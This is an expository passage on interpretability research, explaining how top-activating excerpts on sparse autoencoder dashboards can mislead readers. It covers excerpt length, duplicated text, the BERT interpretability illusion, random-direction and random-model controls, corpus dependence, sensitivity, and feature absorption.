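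They therefore kept only features that had at least fifteen activating passages in the sample and still activated on at least 90% of their shortened excerpts. In one Gemma Scope autoencoder with about a million features, 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled features met both conditions. Some of the others were excluded because they were rare, not because they stopped activating when their excerpts were shortened. The paper's Appendix B lets us separate these two causes, using 2,500 sampled features from each of 29 Gemma Scope autoencoders. The table shows averages.

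| Features in the autoencoder | Features evaluated, of 2,500 | Features left after the excerpt test | Share the excerpt test removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 2,336 | 1,144 | 51.0% |
| 131,000 | 2,438 | 990 | 59.4% |
| 262,000 | 2,381 | 798 | 66.6% |
| 524,000 | 2,339 | 629 | 73.2% |
| 1 million | 2,278 | 485 | 78.8% |

The appendix doesn't explain why slightly fewer than 2,500 features reached the excerpt test, but the reason is probably rarity. If so, rarity removed between 2% and 9% of the sample, and shortened excerpts account for nearly all the other removals. On 112 mostly smaller autoencoders from SAEBench, a benchmark collection, the excerpt test removed 35.6% of features on average.

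Two failures among the fifteen excerpts were enough to exclude a feature, because 90% of fifteen means at least fourteen. The result therefore doesn't show that four-fifths of excerpts leave out what caused the activation. The Gemma Scope autoencoders also set any activation below a learned threshold to zero, so losing some context may have weakened the signal only a little and still pushed it under the threshold. Even so, for most features in the larger autoencoders, at least two of the fifteen excerpts depended on text more than ten tokens back.

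A dashboard visitor can't tell by looking whether an excerpt leaves out the text that caused the activation, because the program computes the shading on the full text before cutting the excerpt. One way to find out is to run the excerpt through the model by itself, as Tian and colleagues did.

In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) measure how much text is needed to activate a neuron. Their program starts with only the token with the highest activation and adds earlier tokens one at a time until the activation reaches half its original value. It then replaces each remaining token with a blank and records how far the activation falls. This showed that "except" activated one neuron only after certain other words. The procedure resembles covering parts of a photograph, and it shows a reader how long the excerpt should be and which words in it matter.

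Some sets of excerpts might also look unrelated because they leave out the text that caused the feature to activate. Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and found no coherent pattern in the top examples for 155 of them. They did not test whether longer excerpts would have revealed one.

### A bracket and a word 60 tokens earlier

The length of an excerpt can affect how a reader interprets a feature. Suppose a feature is active on a closing bracket whenever the word "placebo" has appeared earlier in the text, and in one passage the word comes 60 tokens before the bracket.

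A 17-token window, with eight tokens on either side of the peak, might read "at twelve weeks (4.1 kg) and most of them kept the weight off", with only the closing bracket shaded. A reader would naturally guess that the feature detects closing brackets, or perhaps brackets after a measurement. Some might think of weight loss, partly because of the last few words, which cannot have affected the activation. More excerpts of the same length wouldn't help much, because they would all have a shaded bracket and few would contain "placebo".

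In a 128-token window, the word is visible but unshaded. If the bracket is the 90th token, the reader has to consider the 89 tokens before it and ignore the 38 after it. The reader can look for words that recur across excerpts, but "patients", "trial" and "dose" will recur too, because they appear in the same kind of writing. A careful reader would probably conclude that the feature is active on closing brackets in medical research, which is a better answer than "closing brackets" but still wrong.

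The length of the prompts matters as well as the length of the excerpts. The Neuronpedia page for feature 5621 lists a context size of 1,024 tokens for the autoencoder, but the dashboard's sample uses prompts of only 128 tokens. A cause 200 tokens before a bracket would never have been in the same prompt. If the word that matters came 60 tokens before the bracket, only brackets from the 61st token onwards could have it in their prompt, which is 68 of the 128 positions, or 53%. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, it would be 94%. The dashboard would therefore hide the bracket feature's longest-range uses and understate how often it is active.

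### What to show when the feature is off

The weakly activating photographs in the vision experiments came from the bottom of each unit's activation range. A sparse feature's activation is exactly zero on almost every token, so those tokens are all tied and there is no comparable set of lowest-ranked examples.

One could break the tie at zero by ranking tokens by their values before the ReLU, which can be negative. Borowski and colleagues did the equivalent with images. But an autoencoder's training depends only on the values after the ReLU, so there is little reason to expect the most negative text to be a meaningful opposite of the feature. The experimenter therefore has to choose the contrasting text, and that choice largely determines what a high score means.

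Researchers usually compare activating text with random text. Van der Ben and colleagues compared top-activating sequences with random ones in one of their automatic tests, and EleutherAI compared fifty activating excerpts with twenty random ones. EleutherAI calls random counterexamples a weak test of whether a description is too broad. For instance, random text seldom contains the word "stop", so it will rarely expose the mistake of someone who believes that a feature responds to every "stop" when it doesn't.

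The bracket feature shows how much this matters. Suppose three people, each with a different idea of what activates the feature, do a two-way forced choice with 128-token queries. If they guess whenever their idea fits both queries equally well, their expected scores are as follows.

| Query on which the feature is off | "Closing brackets" | "Closing brackets in medical research" | The true rule |
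|---|---|---|---|
| Random text with no bracket | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A recipe with a closing bracket | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| A medical study with a closing bracket but no "placebo" | 50% | 50% | 100% |

If the experimenter cuts the queries in the last row to 17 tokens, neither query will show the word that matters, so the person who knows the true rule will also fall to 50%. A low score on short queries may therefore not measure how well people understood the feature.

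EleutherAI describes several ways to find harder contrasts. One uses text that activates a feature with a similar direction, but such text may activate the original feature too. Another keeps the activating passage and moves the markings to the wrong tokens, which tests whether a description identifies the right words. A third replaces the active word with a synonym that doesn't activate the feature.

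Passages that use the same words in a different context make particularly useful contrasts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tested a feature whose top excerpts looked like step-by-step reasoning, including one about subtracting 5 from both sides of an equation. The feature was just as active on descriptions of objects that used the same vocabulary, such as a sculpture made of a cube and a rectangle, so it was responding to certain words rather than to reasoning. Experimenters must also measure the activation on every contrast passage, because text that ought to leave a feature off may activate it.

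Kissane and colleagues built an even closer contrast for the "board" feature. They wrote a sentence in which a student in a classroom runs her fingernails on a "chalk", where the obvious next token is "board". The feature did not activate. When they mentioned a chalkboard earlier in the same sentence, it activated on the final "chalk". Both versions end in the same words, so a reader could tell them apart only by knowing about the earlier "board". This is the nearest equivalent in text to two copies of a photograph with different parts covered, but someone has to write and check each pair.

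### Reading takes time and knowledge

People can take in eighteen small photographs almost at a glance and compare them side by side. Eighteen excerpts of 128 tokens total about 2,300 tokens, or roughly 1,700 English words, which take about seven minutes to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. That is for a single feature. With 17-token excerpts, it would take about one minute. Most people given the longer excerpts will probably skim from one shaded word to the next, which makes an unshaded cause hard to find.

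Text can also require knowledge that many readers don't have, whereas almost anyone could recognise what was in most of the photographs. The activation examples that Meng and colleagues took from Neuronpedia are in several languages. Their instructions for judging labels include "Dart constructor colon before super()" as an example of a good description, referring to the programming language Dart. Someone who has never seen Dart would notice little more than that the shaded tokens are colons.

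Even the characters can be hard to read. Some of the excerpts that Kissane and colleagues print show the model's tokens in raw form, so a line break appears as "Ċ" and a quotation mark as a string such as "âĢľ". A reader has to learn this code to understand a feature for line breaks.

### Repeated text

Web text contains many near-duplicates. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found that they made up 3.04% of C4, a large collection of web pages, and 13.63% of RealNews, a collection of news articles, but only 0.39% of text from Wikipedia. Most clusters of near-duplicates in C4 were pairs, but 280 had more than 5,000 members, and one had 250,933. Many of the copies were computer-generated pages, such as sports results.

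Copies are a bigger problem among top excerpts than in a random sample. A model produces the same activations for the same text, so if one copy ranks among a feature's strongest examples, the others in the sample will rank beside it. C4 has about 365 million pages. A random sample of 24,576, the number of prompts behind feature 5621, would include about 17 pages from the largest cluster of copies, nearly enough to fill a panel of twenty. Larger samples are better in most ways, but they include more copies. The smaller sample would usually include none from a cluster of 5,000, while a sample of 392,802, the size behind one of the Gemma Scope 2 dashboards, would include about five.

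Published excerpts repeat each other a little. In the top excerpts that Kissane and colleagues print for a feature active on numbers in sequences, a phrase about the European Union in the 21st century appears twice, and so does a line about a hammer-forged barrel, with a different number each time. Tian and colleagues compared pairs of activating excerpts for the same feature and found that 3.7% shared a run of five or more tokens ending at the active one. Fifteen excerpts make 105 pairs, so that is about four pairs per feature on average. Some of this overlap is legitimate, because a feature for a fixed phrase should have excerpts that repeat it.

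A reader learns little more from several near-identical excerpts than from one. People in the image experiments did much better with many references than with one, and a page of near-copies could lose much of that benefit. It may also make a reader too confident, since twenty excerpts that agree look like strong evidence. Meng and colleagues remove repeated excerpts only when they match exactly apart from capital letters and spacing, so both lines about the barrel would have stayed.

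## Can top-activating sentences suggest a meaning that is not there?

Yes. The sentences that activate a unit most can share an obvious theme even if the unit doesn't respond to that theme in general. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found clear themes for most of the neurons they examined in BERT. But they found themes just as often for random mixtures of neurons, and a neuron's theme tended to change when they took the sentences from a different corpus. These units were very different from the sparse features on today's dashboards, and newer experiments suggest that sparse features are less prone to this problem, though not free of it.

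### One neuron and three themes

BERT produces 768 numbers for every token. Bolukbasi and colleagues used those from its final layer for a marker at the start of each sentence, which are commonly used to summarise the whole sentence. They treated each position as a neuron, so a neuron had one activation per sentence, much as a unit in the vision experiments had one per photograph.

They ran 624,712 sentences through the model. These were 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 sentences from a random sample of Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from online novels.

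On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to be about songs. Its top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the question-answering dataset, its top sentences began with dates and described events such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, its top sentences described characters taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

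Any one of these sets would have been convincing alone. Someone who had seen only the Quora questions might have done well in a forced choice between two new Quora questions, then failed on sentences from a novel. The study did not test this because it asked people to look for patterns, not to predict activations.

### Patterns in random directions

To find out how common the problem was, the researchers gave annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether at least three had something in common. Some sets were the top ten for a neuron, and some were ten sentences picked at random. Others were the top ten for a random direction, which mixes all 768 neurons in random proportions. If $x$ is the list of 768 numbers for a sentence and $v$ is the list of proportions, the activation is

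$$a(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{768} v_i x_i$$

A single neuron is the special case in which one $v_i$ is 1 and the rest are 0. Two annotators judged each set of sentences, knowing which corpus the set came from but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) |
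| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) |

The random directions looked as meaningful as the neurons. With so few sets, the comparison could have missed a real difference of up to about 20 percentage points, but there was no evidence that neurons were easier to interpret. The patterns annotators found were also about equally strong, covering an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, compared with 5.1 for random sentences.

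If almost any direction has a coherent set of top ten sentences, then coherence can't show that a particular neuron is one of the parts the model works with. This is true even if random directions respond to something real, which they may, since they are in the same space that BERT uses.

The 14% for random sentences also understates how often a single reader found a pattern, because it counts only the sets where both annotators found one. At least one annotator found a pattern in 15 of the 29 sets of random sentences. Individual annotators found a pattern in these sets 33% of the time, compared with 84% for neurons and 91% for random directions. People usually read dashboards alone, so 33% is probably the more relevant figure.

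Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora, whereas a neuron with one stable meaning would have had one. This average is less reliable than the other results. The 25 neuron sets appear to include the same neurons in several corpora, so the average probably covers far fewer than 25 neurons. The researchers also decided by hand which descriptions meant the same thing.

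### Why almost any direction has a theme

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of the illusion to the layout of BERT's space, where similar sentences lie close together and each corpus occupies its own region. The top-activating sentences from one corpus may therefore share a trait that the direction doesn't represent, and those from another corpus may share a different one. As a rough analogy, the ten northernmost houses in a country are probably all in the same village and may have the same kind of roof, but "north" doesn't mean that kind of roof. In another country, the ten northernmost houses will be in a different village with different roofs.

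The evidence for separate regions is strong. A simple linear classifier could identify the corpus most sentences came from using the 768 numbers, and a two-dimensional map of the sentences showed four distinct clusters. The corpora also often differed in activation strength, as the ranges of their top ten activations overlapped only 38% of the time across all neurons and pairs of corpora.

The evidence that clusters of similar sentences produce the themes is weaker. For each top sentence, the researchers compared its similarity to the rest of the top ten with its similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the corpus. If the top ten all came from one cluster, the two sets of similarities should overlap heavily. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one (p = 0.0004). Sets with a pattern had the higher overlap in all four corpora,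 but the difference was significant in only two. Clustering therefore seems to contribute, but the overlaps are too close to zero to support the researchers' conclusion that patterns come primarily from clustering.

A few unusual sentences also appeared on many neurons' lists. One Quora question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. The most unusual 1% of the Quora questions, measured by their distance from the others, filled 48% of all top-ten places. They don't fully explain the illusion, which persisted even after the researchers removed the most unusual 10%. But someone looking at one neuron at a time wouldn't notice that the same sentences were on dozens of other lists.

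The researchers also blame the annotators for seeing patterns that weren't there. The six annotators differed a lot in how many patterns they reported. One reported 40 patterns for 25 directions, while another reported 23 patterns for 40 directions. Part of this gap may come from the sets they judged. But over-reading can't be the main cause, because annotators agreed on a pattern far more often for top-activating sentences than for random ones.

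BERT's neurons may still have had some stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. By chance, this would happen for 2/5!, or 1.7%, of neuron-token pairs. It happened for 23% to 30% of pairs in any single corpus, and for 1.9% in all four corpora, compared with about one in 13 million by chance.

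In most of those cases (1.6 of the 1.9 percentage points), the change went the same way in every corpus. If the corpora were unrelated, this would happen in only one case in eight. So some neurons did track certain words across corpora. But the tokens tracked by the most neurons were the double quotation mark and common words such as "can", "is" and "are". A person reading ten questions about song lyrics is unlikely to notice that "can" is slightly more common than usual.

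### Random directions in a sparse autoencoder

There are good reasons to expect fewer false meanings with sparse features. Every BERT neuron had some activation on every sentence, and the top ten sentences were only 0.006% of the Quora questions. Feature 5621, the example from Neuronpedia, was active on about 13,000 tokens in its sample, so twenty excerpts cover about 0.15% of its activity, which is still very little but 25 times the share for BERT. The shading also narrows down the possible meanings, and an autoencoder's training favours using only a few features to explain each token. Repeating the comparison with random directions can test whether these differences help.

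In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, along with others in which some parameters were random. They scored each feature using GPT-4o mini, with no human participants. One copy of GPT-4o mini read up to 15 top-activating passages and wrote a description. A second copy used that description to sort 100 new passages, half of which activated the feature and half of which were random text.

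Features from an ordinary autoencoder scored 0.90 on average, while features whose decoder directions had to stay close to random starting values scored 0.88. This appears to repeat the BERT result. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a high score doesn't show that an autoencoder has learned anything meaningful.

I​t is a weaker parallel than it looks, for two reasons. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. That leaves room for a direction such as

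$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,t$$

where $r$ is the random starting direction and $t$ is any direction at right angles to it. Training can choose $t$ freely, so $d$ can have a similarity of 0.6 with something the autoencoder has learned. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers per token, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a similarity of about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02. The features could therefore be far from random.

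More importantly, the encoder, not the decoder, determines when a feature is active, and in this version training could change the encoder without restriction. So the top excerpts would show a reader something the autoencoder had learned.

The version with a random, fixed encoder is much more like the BERT experiment, because each feature is active wherever the activation along a random direction passes a learned threshold. Only about 30% of those features scored above 0.7. On this evidence, random directions look less meaningful than trained sparse features, which is encouraging for the use of dashboards.

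Still, 30% is a lot. A score of 0.7 becomes 0.4 after correcting for guessing, so the description of such a feature has some predictive value, at least against random text. Some of these random directions had themes clear enough that a person would probably accept them. A coherent page is therefore better evidence for a sparse feature than a coherent top ten was for a BERT neuron, but the page could still be coherent by chance.

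### Features of a network that has learned nothing

One can also randomise the language model instead of the autoencoder. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some of the models had been trained normally, while others had random weights and so could not have learned anything about language. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a large Llama model wrote a description from the top excerpts and then judged whether markings on other excerpts were in the right places.

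In many settings, random models scored close to trained ones. In a control condition, the researchers gave each token a new random representation every time it occurred, and the scores fell to about chance. Among the smallest models, the random ones scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores could distinguish trained single-layer models from random ones.

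*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares findings like this to a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper proposes testing every explanation against explicit alternatives.

The comparison is slightly unfair to dashboard readers, because the salmon had no response to find, whereas the features of a random network do respond to something. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, and found that features in the random models tended to be active on one token or a few. A person who described such a feature as "the word 'stop'" could well be right, and could predict its activation on new text.

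This happens because random weights don't destroy the structure of the text. Suppose the input to a layer is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a long list saying which few ingredients are present, such as which word it is, and the columns of $D$ are the directions for those ingredients. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The random layer changes the directions but not the list $z$, so an autoencoder may recover much the same ingredients after the layer as before it. Real layers do more than multiply, though. Heap and colleagues found signs in small simulations that random networks may also make their inputs sparser. They leave open which effect matters more.

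A reader can be right about when a feature in a random network is active and still be wrong to think that it shows something the model learned. This differs from the mistake in the BERT study, where a reader would be wrong about when neuron 221 is active.

The trained models' features became less specific to single tokens in later layers, while the random models' features did not. Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models. But their result means that a coherent, easy-to-read page for a single word is weak evidence of learning, since a random model can produce one too.

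### The same feature on different text

The BERT study also found that a neuron's apparent meaning depended on the corpus. In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues tested something similar for sparse features in the language models Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They took samples from the Pile, C4, Wikipedia and GitHub code, had a language model label each feature separately on each sample, and scored the labels.

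Some labels changed completely between datasets. Apertus feature 4081 seemed to respond to titles and headings on the Pile. On C4 it seemed to mark the ends of phrases, on Wikipedia passive constructions with "by", and on GitHub comments in assembly-language code. The label for a Pythia feature changed from descriptions of products on the Pile to "disclosures, revelations, or directives" on Wikipedia.

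Another Pythia feature seemed to change meaning between corpora but may not have. Its labels were about bacteria, diseases and infections on the three general corpora, and about computer viruses on GitHub. A broader idea of viruses or infection would cover all four. If that is what the feature represents, a reader who saw only the Pile would have found a real part of its meaning, and comparing corpora would have helped them find the rest.

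Van der Ben and colleagues chose these features as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common such changes are. Their samples were also small, each with 10,000 passages of 32 tokens (320,000 tokens in total), about a tenth of the text behind the page for feature 5621. Of the 258 Pythia features that were active in the Pile sample, only 143 had ten activating passages, so the labels for the rest came from fewer than ten.

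A corpus that rarely activates a feature may also activate it only weakly. Its top ten sentences would then come from the low end of the feature's activation range, where even a clear feature, such as the one for Arabic script, becomes unreliable. Some of the strange labels may describe that weak activity. Checking this would require comparing the strengths of the top activations across corpora, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did for BERT.

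Besides the corpus, the researchers varied which ten of the 100 strongest passages the labelling model saw, which model wrote the label, and how they worded the label. They measured how far each feature kept its score with the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variation between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variation in one feature's score when the conditions change. A value near 1 means features keep their scores, and a value near 0 means the differences between them are mostly noise. The table gives results for two of the four scores. In detection, a language model uses the label to sort activating passages from random ones. In simulation, it predicts how strongly the feature will activate.

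| What varied | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Choice of ten passages | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The wording hardly affected these two scores, and the labelling model affected them somewhat. The scores differed a great deal between corpora, even between the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text. The design of the autoencoder accounted for at most 15% of the variation.

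Simulation scores varied with the choice of passages, probably more because of the scoring than because another ten excerpts would suggest another meaning. Pythia's average scores on the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. Unlucky excerpts for individual features should mostly cancel out in an average over more than 200 features. Apertus had almost the same sequence of averages, so something that affected both models in each draw, such as the selection of test passages, must have moved the scores.

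One Pythia feature received nearly identical labels on all five draws, each about algebraic equations, but its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues also suspect that the test passages caused this spread. Average detection scores barely changed between draws, and the features' scores were so close that small errors could easily change their ranking.

The kind of text a dashboard draws from is therefore a bigger concern for its readers than which of the strongest passages it shows. Someone who sees only excerpts from chat transcripts can't tell what a feature responds to in novels or program code.

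### Mixed corpora and specialised neurons

The obvious remedy is to mix many kinds of text. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that their work on GPT-2 and Pythia may avoid the illusion partly because they used the Pile, which combines books, code, academic papers and other writing. They also studied only neurons whose output weights closely match one particular next token, such as "go". Such a neuron has a clear function, so it is more likely than an ordinary BERT neuron to behave the same way across different kinds of text.

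They didn't test this by comparing corpora, but they counted how many collections each set of top prompts came from. All 50 sets drew on at least two, and the average was 4.3. If prompts from four kinds of writing all lead up to the word "go", a quirk of one corpus is unlikely to be the explanation.

Mixing works less well when a unit's strongest activations all come from one kind of text, a possibility that Neo and colleagues acknowledge. The BERT data suggest that this could happen often. For 62% of the combinations of a neuron and two corpora, all ten top sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other. If the two corpora were ranked together, the top ten would all come from the corpus with the stronger activations, so readers would see a single coherent theme and miss the other.

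Ranking each kind of text separately would avoid this. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets. For neuron 221, separate lists of songs, dates and briefcases would make readers doubt the song theory. For a sparse feature, each list would also need to show how strong the activations are, so that readers don't give weak activations the same weight as strong ones.

Specialised units may offer better protection. Many sparse features need only a single token to activate, and changing the corpus should rarely change the meaning of those features. Readers are more likely to misread features that depend on a longer passage or a general subject, because ten passages from the same kind of writing will share many properties besides the one that activates the feature.

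## What can the top excerpts of a sparse feature leave out?

Top excerpts leave out almost all of a feature's weaker activity. They also can't show similar text on which the feature stays off, and they show little about how the feature affects the model's output. These gaps can exist even when the excerpts share one clear theme. The token lists elsewhere on the page sometimes show an unexpected effect on the output, but someone who only reads the page will almost never learn which text the feature misses.

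### Twenty excerpts out of three thousand activations

A feature that is active on 0.1% of tokens is active about 3,100 times in a sample of 3.1 million tokens, like the one behind feature 5621. If we count one peak token per excerpt, a page of the top twenty excerpts shows about 0.6% of those activations, all of them among the strongest.

Choosing only the top examples hides more of a feature's behavior than showing only twenty. If a use of the feature made up 14% of its activity, twenty random examples would include it at least once about 95% of the time, because $0.86^{20}$ is about 0.05. The top twenty could miss a use that makes up 90% of the activity if that use never produces the strongest activations.

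A larger sample makes the top excerpts even more extreme. In the 100-million-token sample behind one of the Gemma Scope 2 dashboards, a feature active on 0.1% of tokens would be active about 100,000 times, and twenty excerpts would show 0.02% of its activity. The larger sample contains more kinds of text, which helps because a feature's apparent theme can change with the corpus, but the excerpts still show only the strongest activations.

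A dashboard visitor can use the feature's density and the sample size to work out how much activating text the top excerpts leave out, and the histogram shows how strong those missing activations are, but none of these shows what the missing text is about. In the vision experiments, people's accuracy dropped steeply when the photographs had less extreme activations, so it is risky to assume that the rest of a feature's activity resembles the top excerpts.

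### Similar text that doesn't activate the feature

The feature was active in every top excerpt, so the excerpts can't show how often it stays off in similar text. Tian and colleagues measured sensitivity, the share of new, similar texts that activate the feature.

In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini fifteen excerpts for each feature, with the active tokens marked, and asked for new texts that kept whatever the excerpts had in common and varied in the same ways. For a feature with excerpts about watermelons, it might write about a watermelon-eating contest. The researchers then ran ten new texts through the original model and counted how many activated the feature. They deliberately left any written description of the feature out of the prompt. In early trials, adding an automatically generated description made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because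 the descriptions were often too general. This result is mildly encouraging for people who read the excerpts and ignore the label.

Most features did well. In the autoencoder with about a million features, 1,347 of those tested had an interpretability score of at least 0.9, meaning that a language model could predict the feature's activation very accurately from a description of it. Of these, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, 23 had 0.2 or less, and eight had zero. For three of those eight, the test may be at fault, because the new passages began with the words that were meant to activate the feature. Features fail more often when little text comes before those words.

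A rate of 6% would be tolerable for someone browsing, but it probably understates the problem because Tian and colleagues had already dropped rare features and features that stopped activating on their own shortened excerpts. Together, these two filters removed most of the sample. Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

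A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had misunderstood the excerpts. To check this, annotators compared 102 texts with a feature's real excerpts, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real excerpts, compared with 83% of the 24 texts that did activate it. They rated only one of the 62 as unrelated. They rated all 16 control texts, which were written for other features, as unrelated or weakly related.

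People mostly couldn't distinguish text that failed to activate the feature from the excerpts that activated it. Suppose they had to choose between a real activating text and one of these failures, picked whichever seemed indistinguishable from the excerpts, and guessed when both or neither did. The two percentages imply that they would be right about 52% of the time, barely above chance. With only 24 activating texts, the true figure could plausibly be 60%. Either would be far below the scores for extreme photographs, although this comparison uses only the failures, which are the hardest contrasts available.

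Descriptions of ordinary neurons miss far more. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL, all from the best-scoring 0.6%. The neurons were active on only 64% of the phrases that fitted their descriptions, and only half of the phrases that activated them fitted those descriptions. One neuron, described as "days of the week", was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

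These descriptions had scored well because the scoring used only five top excerpts and five random ones for each neuron, and random text rarely shows that a description is too broad. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but is described as active on "2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the five random excerpts will include it only about 0.5% of the time.

Other numbers don't help a visitor estimate sensitivity much either. Sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24 with the interpretability score and −0.06 with how often the feature was active, which dashboards show as density. Typing new text into the dashboard's box is much more useful. If a feature has a sensitivity of 0.5, there is a 15 in 16 chance that at least one of four new sentences of the right kind will fail to activate it.

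### When a narrower feature takes over

Feature absorption causes some of the missed cases. A general feature stops activating on certain words because a more specific feature carries the general feature's information on those words instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named the problem in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and showed why training an autoencoder to be sparse encourages it.

Take the word "short". A model may represent both that it starts with S and that it is this particular word. Write $p$ for the "starts with S" direction and $c$ for the "short" direction, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. The activation to be rebuilt is $p + c$. The tidy solution uses two features, one for each direction, and both are active. But the autoencoder can also move a fraction $\delta$ of the S direction into the "short" feature and turn the S feature down by the same amount:

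$$(1-\delta)\,p + 1\cdot(c + \delta p) = p + c$$

The result is perfect for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, but training penalises the sum of the two activations, which is $2 - \delta$. The penalty is smallest at $\delta = 1$, which turns the S feature off completely.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation. The general ingredient was present in 25% of inputs, and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. The average total activation for the pair is $0.20 + 0.05(2-\delta)$, which is 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with it. If the decoder directions must have length 1, the total falls only to about 0.27. The trained autoencoder learned the absorbing solution. When the ingredients occurred independently, it recovered all of them correctly.

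The same thing happens in real autoencoders. Feature 6510 in one Gemma Scope autoencoder is active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". Feature 1085, which is active on variants of "short", is active there instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as closely aligned with "starts with S" as feature 6510's, but it is active about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching off feature 1085 made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter, but made little difference when the researchers first removed the S component from the feature's direction.

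To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify a token's first letter from the model's activations. The absorption rate is the share of correctly classified tokens on which all the features for that letter are off and one other feature clearly represents it. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders. They think their measure underestimates absorption because it ignores cases where several other features together represent the letter or where the general feature is weakened but still active.

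*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the rates for several training methods on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, using autoencoders with 65,536 features and five training runs per method. Fidelity measures how well the model's predictions are preserved when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activations, and a perfect score is 1.

| Training method | Absorption rate | Fidelity |
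|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 19.1% ± 2.4 | 0.9621 |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% ± 2.0 | 0.9615 |
| C2R | 6.6% ± 1.9 | 0.9628 |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% ± 0.7 | 0.9597 |

Batch TopK is a standard method that keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text. OrtSAE penalises features for having similar directions. C2R, the new method, adds a penalty across the whole batch for spreading one concept over several similar features. Matryoshka autoencoders contain smaller autoencoders that must each work alone, so a general feature in the smallest one can't have gaps that only specific features elsewhere fill.

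In these runs, Matryoshka autoencoders had clearly less absorption and only a tiny loss of fidelity, though Jin and colleagues cite that loss to argue that C2R strikes the best balance. The difference between C2R and OrtSAE is also within the margin of error. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reduced absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B by disrupting the patterns of words occurring together in the training text.

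These repairs look promising, but 19% and 4% are not general rates for sparse features. With Batch TopK, the rate was 14.7% on Llama 3 8B and 0.7% on Qwen3-8B. All these figures concern first letters, which are easy to check. A feature for dogs or for harmful requests could have more gaps or fewer. Absorption probably isn't the only cause of low sensitivity, since Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity also declined as Matryoshka autoencoders got larger.

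Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a different outcome, in which specific features for apples, bananas and pears collapse into one for fruit. Suppose $k$ fruits are present at once, each active feature costs $\lambda$, and $\alpha$ is the size of what distinguishes each fruit from the general direction. Separate features cost $k\lambda$, while a single fruit feature costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $k\alpha^2$. The single feature is cheaper when

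$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

This kind of collapse is less likely to mislead readers, because the excerpts would show various fruits and "fruit" would be a fair description.

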